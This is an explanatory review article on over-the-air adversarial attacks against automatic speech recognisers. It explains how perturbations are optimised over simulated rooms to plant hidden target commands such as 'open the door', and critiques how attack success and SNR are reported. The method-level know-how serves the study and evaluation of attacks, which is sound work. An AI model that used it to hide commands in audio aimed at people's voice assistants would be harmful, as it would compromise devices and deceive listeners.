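# Attack success and imperceptibility in over-the-air adversarial attacks on speech recognition

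## How an altered recording reaches a speech recogniser

Automatic speech recognition software converts recorded speech into text for uses such as voice commands, dictation and captioning. An adversarial attack deliberately alters a recording so that the software transcribes it wrongly, often as a phrase the attacker chose, while a person listening still takes it for the original speech or music. In a direct-input attack, the attacker feeds the altered file straight to the recogniser. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the file and a microphone records it before transcription. An attack on a voice assistant in someone's home would normally have to work this way.

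Researchers judge these attacks by their attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the intended result, and by how much a listener notices. They usually approximate the latter with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the original recording relative to the power of the alteration. Doing well on both at once is hard, and much of the difficulty comes from what happens to a sound on its way to the recogniser.

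### From waveform to transcript

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a list of numbers, called samples. Many recognisers work with 16,000 samples per second. A single sample gives almost no clue to which word someone is speaking, so the software first cuts the waveform into short windows and measures how much energy each window holds at each frequency. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). The frequencies usually follow the mel scale, which spaces them roughly as human hearing does. The result is a sequence of feature vectors, one for each window.

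In a recogniser trained end to end, one neural network takes these features and produces text. DeepSpeech, the target of several early attacks, divides each second into 50 frames and gives every frame a probability for each letter, the space and a special blank symbol. People speak far fewer than 50 letters a second, so the raw output contains many repeats. A rule from a method called connectionist temporal classification turns this output into words by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "h h e – l l – l o" becomes "hello", and the blank between the two runs of l preserves the double letter. Whisper instead uses an encoder network to turn the features into an internal representation of the clip, and a decoder network to generate the text piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it.

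Older hybrid recognisers work in two stages. In Kaldi, the open-source toolkit that Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked in *IMPERIO* (2020), a neural network first estimates how probable each phone (an individual sound of a language) is at each time step. A separate search then looks for the most likely sequence of words, using a pronunciation dictionary and a language model (a statistical model of which words tend to follow which).

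In 2020, Schönherr and colleagues wrote that hybrid systems performed best on many tasks. By 2023, *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, described the end-to-end design as the prominent one. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind a public ranking of recognisers, counts 86 models as of 27 March 2026, some of which use large language models as decoders. Kaldi is not among the four common toolkits the paper covers. Much of the evidence on over-the-air attacks therefore concerns recognisers at least a generation old. Wav2vec2, which learns speech features from unlabelled audio, is a partial exception because its family of encoders is still on the leaderboard and a new over-the-air attack targeted it in 2026.

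### Carrier and perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. For audio, the usual notation is

$$x' = x + \delta$$

Here $x$ is the carrier, the original recording of speech or music, stored as a list of samples. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of the same length that gives the change to each sample, and $x'$ is the file that the attacker uses.

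A targeted attack must make the recogniser output a transcript that the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, had little interest in untargeted attacks because turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" hardly helps an attacker. But untargeted attacks can do much more damage than a misspelling. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test in which smartphones re-recorded 100 English utterances from three speakers, played indoors through a loudspeaker. Measured against the words spoken, the word error rate was 7.45% for unaltered speech and 78.23% for the altered versions. Errors at that rate would ruin a dictated letter, but they would not let an attacker issue a chosen command, such as one to unlock a door.

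What the attacker knows about the recogniser matters as much as the goal. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the numerical weights set in training, and can use them to compute a gradient, which shows how much a small change to each sample in the recording would raise or lower the probability of the target phrase. Gradient descent means nudging all the samples in the helpful direction and repeating, often thousands of times. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and must either submit recordings and learn from the results, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it carries over. Yakura and Sakuma, in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), reviewed the black-box attacks of the time and found them weak. One could produce target phrases of two words at most, even with direct input. Another, built on DeepSpeech 2 and tried on Google Voice,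 changed the transcript but could not control what it changed to. The targeted experiments described below all assume a white-box attacker, so they test what is physically possible more than what a stranger could do to a commercial product.

This line of work began with Carlini and Wagner's paper. Earlier targeted attacks had to synthesise new audio from scratch, or could reach only phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner ran gradient descent through all of Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, from the transcript back to the raw samples. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's energy and a loss that falls as the target phrase becomes more probable. Each time they found a solution, they lowered a cap on the perturbation's loudness and resumed the search, until they could find no more.

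Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and gave each one 10 wrong transcripts as targets. The recogniser produced the exact target transcript in every case. On average, the perturbation's peak amplitude was 31 decibels below that of the original recording, or about one thirty-fifth as large. The altered recordings were fed directly to the recogniser, and Carlini and Wagner reported that they stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Digitally adding random noise could also make them fail, even at levels too low to change the transcripts of ordinary recordings.

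### Loudspeaker, room and microphone

Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020), in *Metamorph*, show an attack failing over the air. They added a perturbation to a clip of someone saying "this is for you", and DeepSpeech transcribed the file as "power off". When they played the altered clip through the air, the transcript was "this is fo youd", which is nearly the original sentence. They then measured the parts of the route to the recogniser separately.

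Manufacturers build loudspeakers and microphones for human hearing, so these devices largely remove frequencies outside the audible range, along with any part of a perturbation that depends on them. An ultrasonic perturbation would also fail because recognisers such as DeepSpeech analyse only frequencies up to about 8 kHz. Within the audible range, the response is uneven and varies between devices. Chen and colleagues put a good loudspeaker in an anechoic chamber, a room whose lining absorbs echoes, and played a rising tone to four receivers half a metre away. Between 2 and 4 kHz, the response of an iPhone 8 varied by 6 decibels and that of a Samsung S7 by 3. When they played adversarial examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method in the same chamber, every transcript from every receiver contained wrong characters, even with no echo and hardly any distance. Lower volume alone does no harm,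 because the recogniser normalises loudness first.

Echoes are harder to deal with. Imagine a perfect click from the loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the click by the straight path and then a series of copies from the walls, floor and furniture, later and mostly weaker. That series is the room impulse response, $h$, for one position of the loudspeaker and one of the microphone. Any recording is a string of clicks of different heights, one per sample, so the microphone receives the sum of all their delayed and scaled copies. This sum is the convolution of the recording with the impulse response:

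$$r(n) = \sum_{m} x'(m)\, h(n-m)$$

For example, suppose a three-sample perturbation is $(4, -2, 1)$ and the impulse response is $(1, 0.5, 0.25)$. The direct sound arrives at full strength, an echo arrives at half strength one sample later, and another arrives at quarter strength one sample after that.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
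| First echo | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second echo | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sum at the microphone | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The echo of the 4 cancels the −2 that follows it, and the echoes make the perturbation longer. If the microphone moves to a spot where the first echo is missing, the impulse response becomes $(1, 0, 0.25)$ and the same perturbation arrives as $(4, -2, 2, -0.5, 0.25)$. The carrier passes through the same filter, but this disrupts ordinary speech far less than it disrupts a perturbation tuned sample by sample to one exact waveform.

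Real impulse responses are much longer than three samples. Schönherr and colleagues simulated responses up to 8,192 samples long, or about half a second at 16,000 samples per second. A response's shape depends on the size of the room, its reflecting surfaces, the people and furniture in it, and the positions of the two devices, so an attacker who has never been in the room cannot predict it exactly. Chen and colleagues found that at half a metre, the direct sound is so much stronger than the echoes that the room adds little distortion. At 8 metres, the difference in strength was smaller, the echoes reinforced some frequencies and cancelled others, and none of the Carlini and Wagner examples succeeded in an office.

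Background noise then mixes with the arriving sound. Chen and colleagues digitally mixed adversarial examples with voices, music and engine noise. The recogniser still output nearly all the target characters when the recording was more than about 26 decibels stronger than the noise. With human voices as the noise, the share dropped quickly as the ratio fell from 26 to 22 decibels. This ratio compares the played recording with the noise in the room, whereas the SNR of an attack compares the carrier with the perturbation. Noise is probably the smallest obstacle, because an attacker can wait for a quiet moment.

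The last obstacle is timing. A recogniser divides incoming sound into windows starting from when it begins to listen, and the attacker does not control that moment. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (Dörr, Markert and colleagues, 2020) isolated this effect by adding less than 0.05 seconds of silence before otherwise unchanged audio. For four examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method, this moved DeepSpeech's transcript up to 30 single-character edits away from the target. DeepSpeech's windows advance by 320 samples, so only a shift by a multiple of 320 restores the original division. In Lingvo, another end-to-end recogniser, the windows advance by 512 samples and the errors rose and fell with a period of 512, which is good evidence that window placement causes them. Aiming for the right offset is not feasible in practice, because sound travels only 2.1 centimetres in the sixteenth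 of a millisecond that one sample lasts.

### Searching over many rooms at once

An attacker who could measure the impulse response between the loudspeaker and the victim's device could easily compensate for it. But the measurement would require control of the device beforehand, as Chen and colleagues point out, and an attacker with that much access would have little need for the attack. A solution came from image recognition. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) set out to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier would label as a rifle from any angle. They optimised the pattern on its shell for the average over many simulated photographs, with random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise, rather than for a single photograph.

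Robust optimisation, which papers usually call expectation over transformation, does the same for sound, with rooms in place of viewpoints. In the form that Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) use in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\,\ell\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\,\big] \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\| < \epsilon$$

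The transformation $t$ is one simulated playback, drawn at random from a collection $\mathcal{T}$. The recogniser is $f$, the target phrase is $y$, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the recogniser's output is close to the target. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over playbacks, and $\epsilon$ caps the size of the perturbation. In practice, the program picks a random room, convolves the altered recording with that room's impulse response, runs the recogniser on the result, and computes how each sample of $\delta$ should change to bring the transcript closer to the target. It makes a small change to $\delta$, then repeats the process with another room. The program can compute gradients through the simulated room because convolution consists only of multiplications and additions.

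The result then depends on what $\mathcal{T}$ includes. Yakura and Sakuma used 615 impulse responses recorded in real spaces, confined the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary devices reproduce, and added random noise. Schönherr and colleagues generated box-shaped rooms with random dimensions, reverberation times and device positions. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) combined more than 700 simulated rooms with a filter for the devices, and added a random length of silence at each end of the clip to deal with the window problem. Qin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows what kinds of room are likely but not which one it will be. They tested their examples only in simulated rooms, so their results do not show how well the examples would work through a real loudspeaker.

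Optimising an average does not guarantee success on any given occasion. Athalye and colleagues' classifier gave the printed turtle the intended label, rifle, in 82 of 100 photographs, but gave a printed baseball its intended label, espresso, in only 59. They also observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which makes sense, since a single $\delta$ then has to work under many conditions instead of one. Carlini and Wagner had found the same with audio that was never played aloud. Making an example withstand faint synthetic noise raised the perturbation by about 10 decibels, and making it withstand MP3 compression raised it by about 15. Loudspeakers, rooms and badly timed windows require much more tolerance than that, although louder parts of the carrier may hide some of the added sound, an effect known as masking.

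## How success and signal-to-noise ratio are measured

The extra 10 or 15 decibels that Carlini and Wagner needed to withstand noise or compression are ratios on a logarithmic scale. Papers on over-the-air attacks use the same scale for the SNR, which Yakura and Sakuma define as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta}, \qquad P_x=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^2, \qquad P_\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t^2$$

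The carrier's power, $P_x$, is the average of its squared samples over a clip of $T$ samples, and $P_\delta$ is the same average for the perturbation. Because the samples are squared, a tenfold difference in amplitude is a hundredfold difference in power.

| SNR | Carrier power ÷ perturbation power | Perturbation amplitude relative to the carrier's |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 | 10% |
| 10 dB | 10 | 32% |
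| 0 dB | 1 | 100% |

A negative SNR means that the perturbation is stronger than the carrier. Yakura and Sakuma got −4.2 dB with a clip of a Bach cello suite when they left the recorded room responses out of their search, so the perturbation had about 2.6 times the power of the music. At the high end, *TransferBreaker* (2026) keeps its SNR at 27 dB, so the perturbations have about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech.

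Some decibel figures in this literature look like SNRs but measure something else. Carlini and Wagner's 31 dB, for instance, compares peak amplitudes rather than power. Two perturbations with the same peak can differ in power by 20 dB if one reaches that peak in every sample and the other reaches it in one sample out of a hundred and is silent in the rest. Sign conventions also vary. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), a paper on software that identifies who is speaking, reports a "noise level" of −18.84 dB for its strongest attack and −33.96 dB for its weakest. On that scale, a lower number means a quieter perturbation.

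### Silences and segmental SNR

The SNR formula averages power over the whole clip, including the silence. In *Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of 62,279 clips of people reading Persian sentences aloud, the median clip is 30% silence, most of it before the first word and after the last. Suppose an attacker adds a steady hiss to such a clip. The carrier's average power is 70% of its power during speech, which lowers the SNR by 1.5 decibels. Trimming the silence would raise the SNR by the same amount without changing how the hiss sounds behind the words.

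Yakura and Sakuma's formula does not correct for silence in a recording, but engineers who test speech coders, the software that compresses phone calls, have a standard way to do so. *Measuring Speech Activity* (Kabal, 1997) explains the method, which divides the average power of the recording by the fraction of time that contains speech. Short gaps inside an utterance count as speech, but longer ones do not, because listeners start to hear a gap as a pause at around 350 to 400 milliseconds. The International Telecommunication Union maintains the standard, *Objective measurement of active speech level*, which has a new edition from July 2026.

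Added noise is also easier to hear during pauses, because there is no speech to cover it. *TransferBreaker* measured about four hours of altered Polish speech and found the added noise spread almost evenly over time. The recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility, but only 3.0 on a measure of sound quality that runs to about 4.5. The paper attributes the lower quality mainly to noise between words, which may be faintly audible even at 27 dB.

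Segmental SNR takes account of where the noise falls. It cuts the clip into $K$ short segments, works out the SNR in decibels for each segment, and averages the results. With $\mathrm{SNR}_k$ for the SNR of segment $k$ alone, Schönherr and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{SNR_{seg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{SNR}_k$$

The order of the steps makes a large difference. For example, a clip might have a loud half and a quiet half, each treated as one segment, and the perturbation might have an average power of 1.

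| Carrier power (loud, quiet) | Perturbation power (loud, quiet) | Whole-clip SNR | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1 | 1, 1 | 17 dB | 10 dB |
| 100, 1 | 1.98, 0.02 | 17 dB | 17 dB |
| 100, 0.0001 | 1, 1 | 17 dB | −10 dB |

In the second row, the attacker moves most of the perturbation under the loud half, and only the segmental SNR improves. In the third row, the quiet half is nearly silent, and the segmental SNR drops by 20 dB while the whole-clip SNR barely changes. Comparing a segmental SNR of 8 dB from one paper with a whole-clip SNR of 8 dB from another therefore reveals little about which attack is quieter.

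The segmental formula fails on completely silent segments because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This matters in practice because in 67% of the *Neyshekar* clips, the recording equipment or software had pushed the pauses down to the lowest level that the file format can represent. An evaluator has to set a floor or leave such segments out. *Investigations on the Optimal Estimation of Speech Envelopes*, a study of noise removal, averages a similar measure only over the segments that contain speech. The choice can easily change a segmental SNR by several decibels.

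### Before or after the room

To find the perturbation, an evaluator subtracts the carrier from the altered recording. This is simple when both files are at the same volume. But if the attacker halves the altered file's amplitude, perhaps to avoid overloading the loudspeaker, the subtraction counts the missing half of the carrier as noise, and even a file with no perturbation would have a measured signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB.

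Changing a recording's volume can also inflate its SNR. In *SDR*, a critique of how researchers score speech separation, Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018) mix speech with unrelated noise of equal power, which gives an SNR of 0 dB. Halving the volume of the mixture raises the SNR to 3 dB, although the balance of speech and noise is the same. They propose rescaling the reference to fit the other recording as closely as possible before subtracting one from the other.

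Because a room is a kind of filter, one popular scoring toolkit also passed the reference through whatever filter fit best. Le Roux and colleagues show that this can raise the score of a badly distorted signal. They designed a filter that removed most of the frequencies in a sentence. The damaged sentence scored −4.7 dB when only the volume was adjusted, but the toolkit gave it 11.6 dB because it had applied similar damage to the reference before comparing the two.

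Schönherr and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the real room's impulse response separately. They apply it to both the carrier and the altered file, then compute the segmental SNR from the two filtered files. They argue that this is closer to what a person in the room would hear. Yakura and Sakuma compute their SNR from the files before playback.

The two approaches can give quite different results. In the earlier example, the perturbation was $(4, -2, 1)$ and the impulse response was $(1, 0.5, 0.25)$. The squares of the perturbation's samples add up to 21 in the file and about 17 at the microphone, a loss of 0.9 decibels, because an echo cancels part of the perturbation. If the carrier hardly changes from one sample to the next, the direct sound and the two echoes reinforce each other and raise its amplitude by a factor of 1.75, or 4.9 decibels. The SNR at the microphone is then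 5.8 decibels higher than in the file. A small loudspeaker with weak bass could instead lower the SNR for deep-toned music, by removing much of the carrier and leaving a perturbation at higher frequencies intact.

Some set-ups have no single ratio to report. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) describes a test that played the original audio from one loudspeaker and the adversarial signal from another. The sounds mix in the air, so their ratio depends on the volume of each loudspeaker and the position of the microphone or listener. In the paper's tests with one loudspeaker, transcription got worse at high SNRs because the sound overloaded the microphone. A weaker perturbation would not overload a microphone, so "SNR" there presumably means the level of the playback relative to the test chamber's background noise.

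Subtraction also makes little sense for the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which alters a set of speech features and has a neural network generate a new waveform from them. Two waveforms can sound alike and still differ sample by sample. The paper therefore compares its attack with others only at settings where three automatic quality scores are all at least 2.5, rather than matching the attacks by perturbation size.

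### Which transcript counts

Yakura and Sakuma, Protopopov, and Schönherr and colleagues all count a targeted attack as successful only if the transcript matches the chosen phrase exactly. This rule makes sense for voice commands, where one wrong word may mean that nothing happens. However, an attack under development can stay at 0% for a long time while its transcripts steadily improve. Yakura and Sakuma therefore also tracked the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the transcript into the target. One of their clips produced "hello world" in 60% of plays through a loudspeaker, with an average edit distance of 1.1.

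Word error rate gives partial credit for whole words:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference text. For a targeted attack, the reference is usually the chosen phrase, and the attacker wants a low WER. For an untargeted attack, the reference is what the speaker said, and the attacker wants a high WER.

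The failed attack from Chen and colleagues shows how much WER depends on the reference text. Someone said "this is for you", the target was "power off", and the recogniser transcribed the playback as "this is fo youd". Two of the four words in the true sentence are wrong, so the WER against that sentence is 50%. Against the target, all four transcribed words are errors and the target has only two words, so the WER is 200%. The attack did moderate damage to the transcription but came nowhere near producing the target.

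WER against the true transcript also needs a control, because playback itself causes errors. The playback test in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* used unaltered speech played over the same equipment as its control. There is also no obvious WER at which an untargeted attack counts as successful, so an evaluator who wants a success rate has to choose a threshold.

For targeted attacks, the average WER does not determine how many plays are transcribed exactly as the target. Suppose an attacker plays a clip three times with "open the door" as the target. The WER is 33% if two plays are perfect and the third gets every word wrong, and it is also 33% if each play gets one word wrong. The success rate is 67% in the first case and zero in the second. In Protopopov's most successful test, the average WER against the target was 9%, but only 40% of plays gave an exact match.

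An attack's measured success can also rise or fall with the recogniser's settings, even if the audio stays the same. Szurley and Kolter transcribed the same kind of attack with and without a language model, and note that the language model can correct wrong words and so sometimes lowers the error rate.

### Success out of how many attempts

An attacker might start with 25 carriers and find a perturbation that works in simulation for 20 of them. The attacker then plays each of the 20 altered files five times. Ten files produce the target phrase in one of their five playbacks, and the other ten never produce it. The success rate is 50% of the files for which the search found a solution, 40% of all the files tried, or 10% of playbacks. All three figures are correct, but a paper that reports only one of them can mislead readers.

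Protopopov played one altered recording ten times in each experiment, so his 40% means four successful plays out of ten. It doesn't measure how often the method would work on other recordings. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) test simulated playback by applying ten transformations to each file, such as a shift in timing, an artificial room response or random noise, and recording the WER each time. This covers more conditions than ten plays in one room, but only those the simulation can produce.

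Yakura and Sakuma's main result is a success rate of 100%. They combined two pieces of music with three target phrases. For each of the six pairs, they saved 500 versions of the altered clip from different stages of the search and played each version ten times, which took more than 18 hours per pair. From the versions that succeeded every time, both through a loudspeaker and over FM radio, they reported the one with the highest SNR. A 100% success rate was therefore a condition for selection. The result shows that a version this reliable existed for all six pairs, but not that a typical output of the method works every time.

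Choosing and scoring clips on the same plays also favours lucky clips. A clip that works four times in five has about a 1% chance of passing 20 plays in a row, so with 500 candidates a few might pass by luck. Scoring the selected clips on a fresh set of plays would have removed this bias.

### Playing the same file again

An attacker does not necessarily need every play to work. If each play succeeds with probability $p$, and the plays are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ plays is

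$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Yakura and Sakuma mean something like this when they say that a clip with a 50% success rate will succeed once in two attempts. By the formula, such a clip has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two plays and a 97% chance in five. Even if $p$ is 10%, the chance in five plays is 41%. Accepting a lower success rate per play can also allow a higher SNR. For "hello world" in the Bach clip, the highest SNR was 9.3 dB among versions that always worked and 11.9 dB among those that worked at least half the time.

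Repeated plays in one room are not independent, because the file, loudspeaker, microphone and impulse response stay the same. If the room's echoes spoil a perturbation on one play, they will spoil it on the next. Mainly the background noise and the placement of the recogniser's windows change between plays. These changes matter, since some of Yakura and Sakuma's clips worked on some plays and failed on others in the same room.

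Suppose a clip works on 90% of plays in half of all rooms and on 10% of plays in the other half. The average is 50%, for which the formula promises 97% after five plays. In the favourable rooms five plays almost always suffice, but in the others the chance is only 41%, so the true figure over all rooms is about 70%. The error always goes in this direction. With $p_r$ for the success rate in room $r$ and $\bar p$ for the average over rooms,

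$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[1-(1-p_r)^n\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$. Replays also give anyone nearby more chances to notice something odd, a cost that the SNR of the file does not include.

### One experiment, several verdicts

In *Imperio*, Schönherr and colleagues created their altered recordings using simulated rooms but tested them in real ones. Most tests took place in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres with adjustable acoustics, with the loudspeaker some 3 metres from the microphone. The laboratory's reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, could be as short as 0.42 seconds.

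For each condition, they made 20 altered files and played each one five times, except for some they dropped because the perturbation pushed the samples past the maximum value a file can hold. They report the average WER against the target phrase and the number of files that reached a WER of 0%. A file apparently counted if it reached 0% in at least one play. The counts are always out of 20, so the average WER may be based on somewhat fewer files.

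They varied two settings that affect the trade-off between noise and success. The first was the filter length, which is how much of each simulated impulse response the search took into account. It was 512, 1,024 or 8,192 samples (32 milliseconds, 64 milliseconds or half a second). The second was whether masking thresholds, which they call hearing thresholds, restricted the perturbation. These thresholds estimate how loud a sound can be at each moment and frequency before it becomes audible next to the carrier. The results below are for a speech carrier and a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds.

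| Filter length | Masking thresholds | Segmental SNR | WER against target | Exact successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | No | 7.6 dB | 42.2% | 5 of 20 |
| 512 | Yes | 11.5 dB | 70.0% | 0 of 20 |
| 1,024 | No | 7.7 dB | 34.9% | 5 of 20 |
| 1,024 | Yes | 10.4 dB | 62.7% | 0 of 20 |
| 8,192 | No | 3.2 dB | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 8,192 | Yes | 5.5 dB | 69.6% | 2 of 20 |

With the shortest filter, the thresholds improved the segmental SNR by 3.9 decibels, but they raised WER by 28 percentage points and eliminated all five exact successes. With the longest filter, they improved the segmental SNR by only 2.3 decibels and raised WER by 36 points, which is more than twice the increase per decibel, but the number of exact successes did not change. The thresholds therefore harmed the attack most with the longest filter if success is measured by WER, but did not harm it at all with that filter if success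 is measured by exact matches.

Schönherr and colleagues lean towards the second view. Their attacker needs only one working file, and can make a batch and keep the most robust. This is reasonable, but the attacker would have to know beforehand which of the 20 files will work in the victim's room. The counts are also very small. Two successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 1% and 32%, so the thresholds could have substantially affected the rate of exact successes without a clear change in the counts. The rise in WER appears with all three filters and is better evidence that making the attack quieter made it less effective.

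The SNR figures are also uncertain. The files made with the shortest filter and no thresholds average 7.6 decibels, with a spread of 6.7, which is larger than the gain from the thresholds. Segmental SNR also counts all added noise, including noise that the thresholds have moved to where it should be inaudible. As Schönherr and colleagues point out, the audible improvement may therefore be larger than the measured one, though only listening tests can show by how much.

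More reverberation made the attack harder. Without thresholds, raising the reverberation time to 0.65 seconds increased the shortest filter's WER from 42.2% to 91.6% and reduced its exact successes from five to none. The longest filter's WER rose from 33.3% to 68.7%, but it kept its two successes. Judged by exact matches, the longest filter looks worse than the shortest in the drier room, but it looks better on both measures in the more echoing room.

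Distance affected WER less regularly. With the longest filter, WER generally rose as the microphone moved from 1 to 6 metres away. The rise slowed beyond about 2 metres when masking thresholds were used, and without them WER fell at some of the larger distances.

The researchers then went to three ordinary rooms and played files made with the longest filter, both with and without a clear path between the loudspeaker and microphone. To block the path, they put the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture and meeting rooms, and outside the office with the door open.

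| Room | Reverberation time | Distance, clear path | WER, clear path | Exact | WER, blocked path | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room | 0.80 s | 2.9 m | 40.0% | 2 of 20 | 71.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room | 0.74 s | 1.9 m | 55.3% | 1 of 20 | 62.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Office | 0.64 s | 3.7 m | 74.0% | 1 of 20 | 82.7% | 1 of 20 |

Surprisingly, the lecture room gave the best results with a clear path, even though it had the longest reverberation time. Distance may partly explain the office's poor results, but it doesn't explain why the lecture room did better than the meeting room, where the loudspeaker was closer. Reverberation time is evidently too crude a measure to predict whether an attack will work in a given room. Blocking the path raised WER in every room, but one file still worked in the office from outside the door, which is the most worrying result in the table if an attacker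 needs only one success.

The last comparison concerns what the attacker knows about the room. Schönherr and colleagues made one set of files with a wide range of simulated rooms and another with rooms chosen to resemble the laboratory. Both sets used the shortest filter and three kinds of carrier.

| Carrier | Segmental SNR, wide range | WER, wide range | WER, matched rooms | Exact, wide range | Exact, matched rooms |
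|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7.6 dB | 42.2% | 65.0% | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Music | 10.7 dB | 61.1% | 63.2% | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Birdsong | 1.2 dB | 71.7% | 84.5% | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With the wide range of rooms, birdsong had the worst segmental SNR and WER of the carriers, although the silences between chirps may partly explain its low SNR. The wide range of rooms gave better WERs than the matched rooms for every carrier. Schönherr and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need to know the room and is more likely to succeed without that knowledge.

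The exact successes do not support the stronger half of that conclusion. The matched rooms did better for music and birdsong, and over all three carriers each approach succeeded with 6 files out of 60. The matching was also imperfect, because the simulated rooms had ceilings between 3 and 5 metres high, while the laboratory's was about 2.8 metres. A wide range of simulated rooms did about as well as this attempt at matching, which still suggests that an unfamiliar room offers little protection.

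## What it means for an attack to be imperceptible

Papers often call a perturbation "imperceptible", "inaudible" or "stealthy", but these words can stand for four different claims. Suppose an attacker hides the phrase "open the door" in a recording of a solo cello, and the perturbation sounds like a faint hiss.

The strongest claim is that a listener cannot tell the altered file from the original. To test it, someone wearing headphones switches back and forth between the two. The listener would probably notice the hiss in the altered file when the cello pauses, because the original is silent there.

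A weaker claim is that a listener who doesn't have the original hears nothing odd. Customers in a café where the altered recording is playing, for example, have nothing to compare it with and might not notice the same hiss.

Listeners may notice an attack's hiss but think it ordinary, because old recordings and cheap loudspeakers also hiss. A hiss that rose and fell with the rhythm of speech would be harder to dismiss.

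The weakest claim of imperceptibility is that listeners cannot make out the hidden phrase. An attack can meet this standard even if everyone in a café notices a strange pulsing hiss, as long as nobody hears "open the door" in it.

An attack that meets a strict standard usually meets the looser ones too, but not always. For example, customers might not be suspicious of a perturbation that sounded like someone at the next table saying "open the door", even though they would understand every word.

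### What listeners notice

Yakura and Sakuma conclude that their music clips are "almost unnoticeable to humans". They recruited 25 people online for each of six clips. Between 32% and 56% of listeners, depending on the clip, said they heard something abnormal. When they were told that the clip contained a voice, nobody could write down the phrase. When they were given eight phrases to choose from, most still said they were not sure, and at most two people per clip picked the right one.

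The clips therefore kept the phrase secret, but many people noticed something wrong with the sound. It is less clear whether they would have thought it ordinary, though one compared it to a bad Skype connection and another heard birds in the background, which suggests that they might have. Yakura and Sakuma give no figures for unaltered music, so some of the 32% may be people who would find something abnormal in any clip. They also cite a wider gap for CommanderSong, an earlier attack on songs, in which about 65% of listeners noticed abnormal noise but only 2.2% realised that the words had changed.

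*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr et al., 2018) tested intelligibility separately from sound quality. Listeners transcribed 21 recordings, some original and some altered. Their error rates did not differ significantly between the two, and the researchers concluded that nobody could understand the hidden commands. But the altered recordings scored considerably lower than the originals on sound quality, according to *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020), a review of such tests.

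Asking people whether they understood a sound is not enough to show that they did. *PhantomSound* (2023) had 20 volunteers imagine they were talking to a voice assistant while a perturbation played. They could answer that they heard it but took it for normal noise, that it sounded strange, or that they understood its meaning. Some chose the last answer, but the perturbations were meaningless fragments of speech and the volunteers' interpretations were wrong.

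Vadillo and Santana tested several of the standards on the same attack. They fooled a small network that recognises spoken commands by adding perturbations to one-second recordings of words such as "yes" and "stop". Earlier papers treated a perturbation as acceptable if its peak was at least 32 decibels below the recording's peak. Excluding clips with no speech, about 90% or more of the altered clips for each word met that limit.

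Eighteen people then took an ABX test. In each trial they heard the original and the altered clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. They were right 97% of the time when the spoken word was quiet, 92% when it was medium and 56% when it was loud. The last figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it comes from only 36 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 72%.

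In another part of the experiment, participants heard single clips and rated how natural each one sounded. The scale separated noise that a cheap microphone or the surroundings might cause from noise that seemed artificial. For quiet words, listeners placed 87% of the altered clips on the artificial side, compared with 15% of the originals. For loud words, the altered clips were rated slightly more natural than the originals. People identified the spoken word about equally well in both versions.

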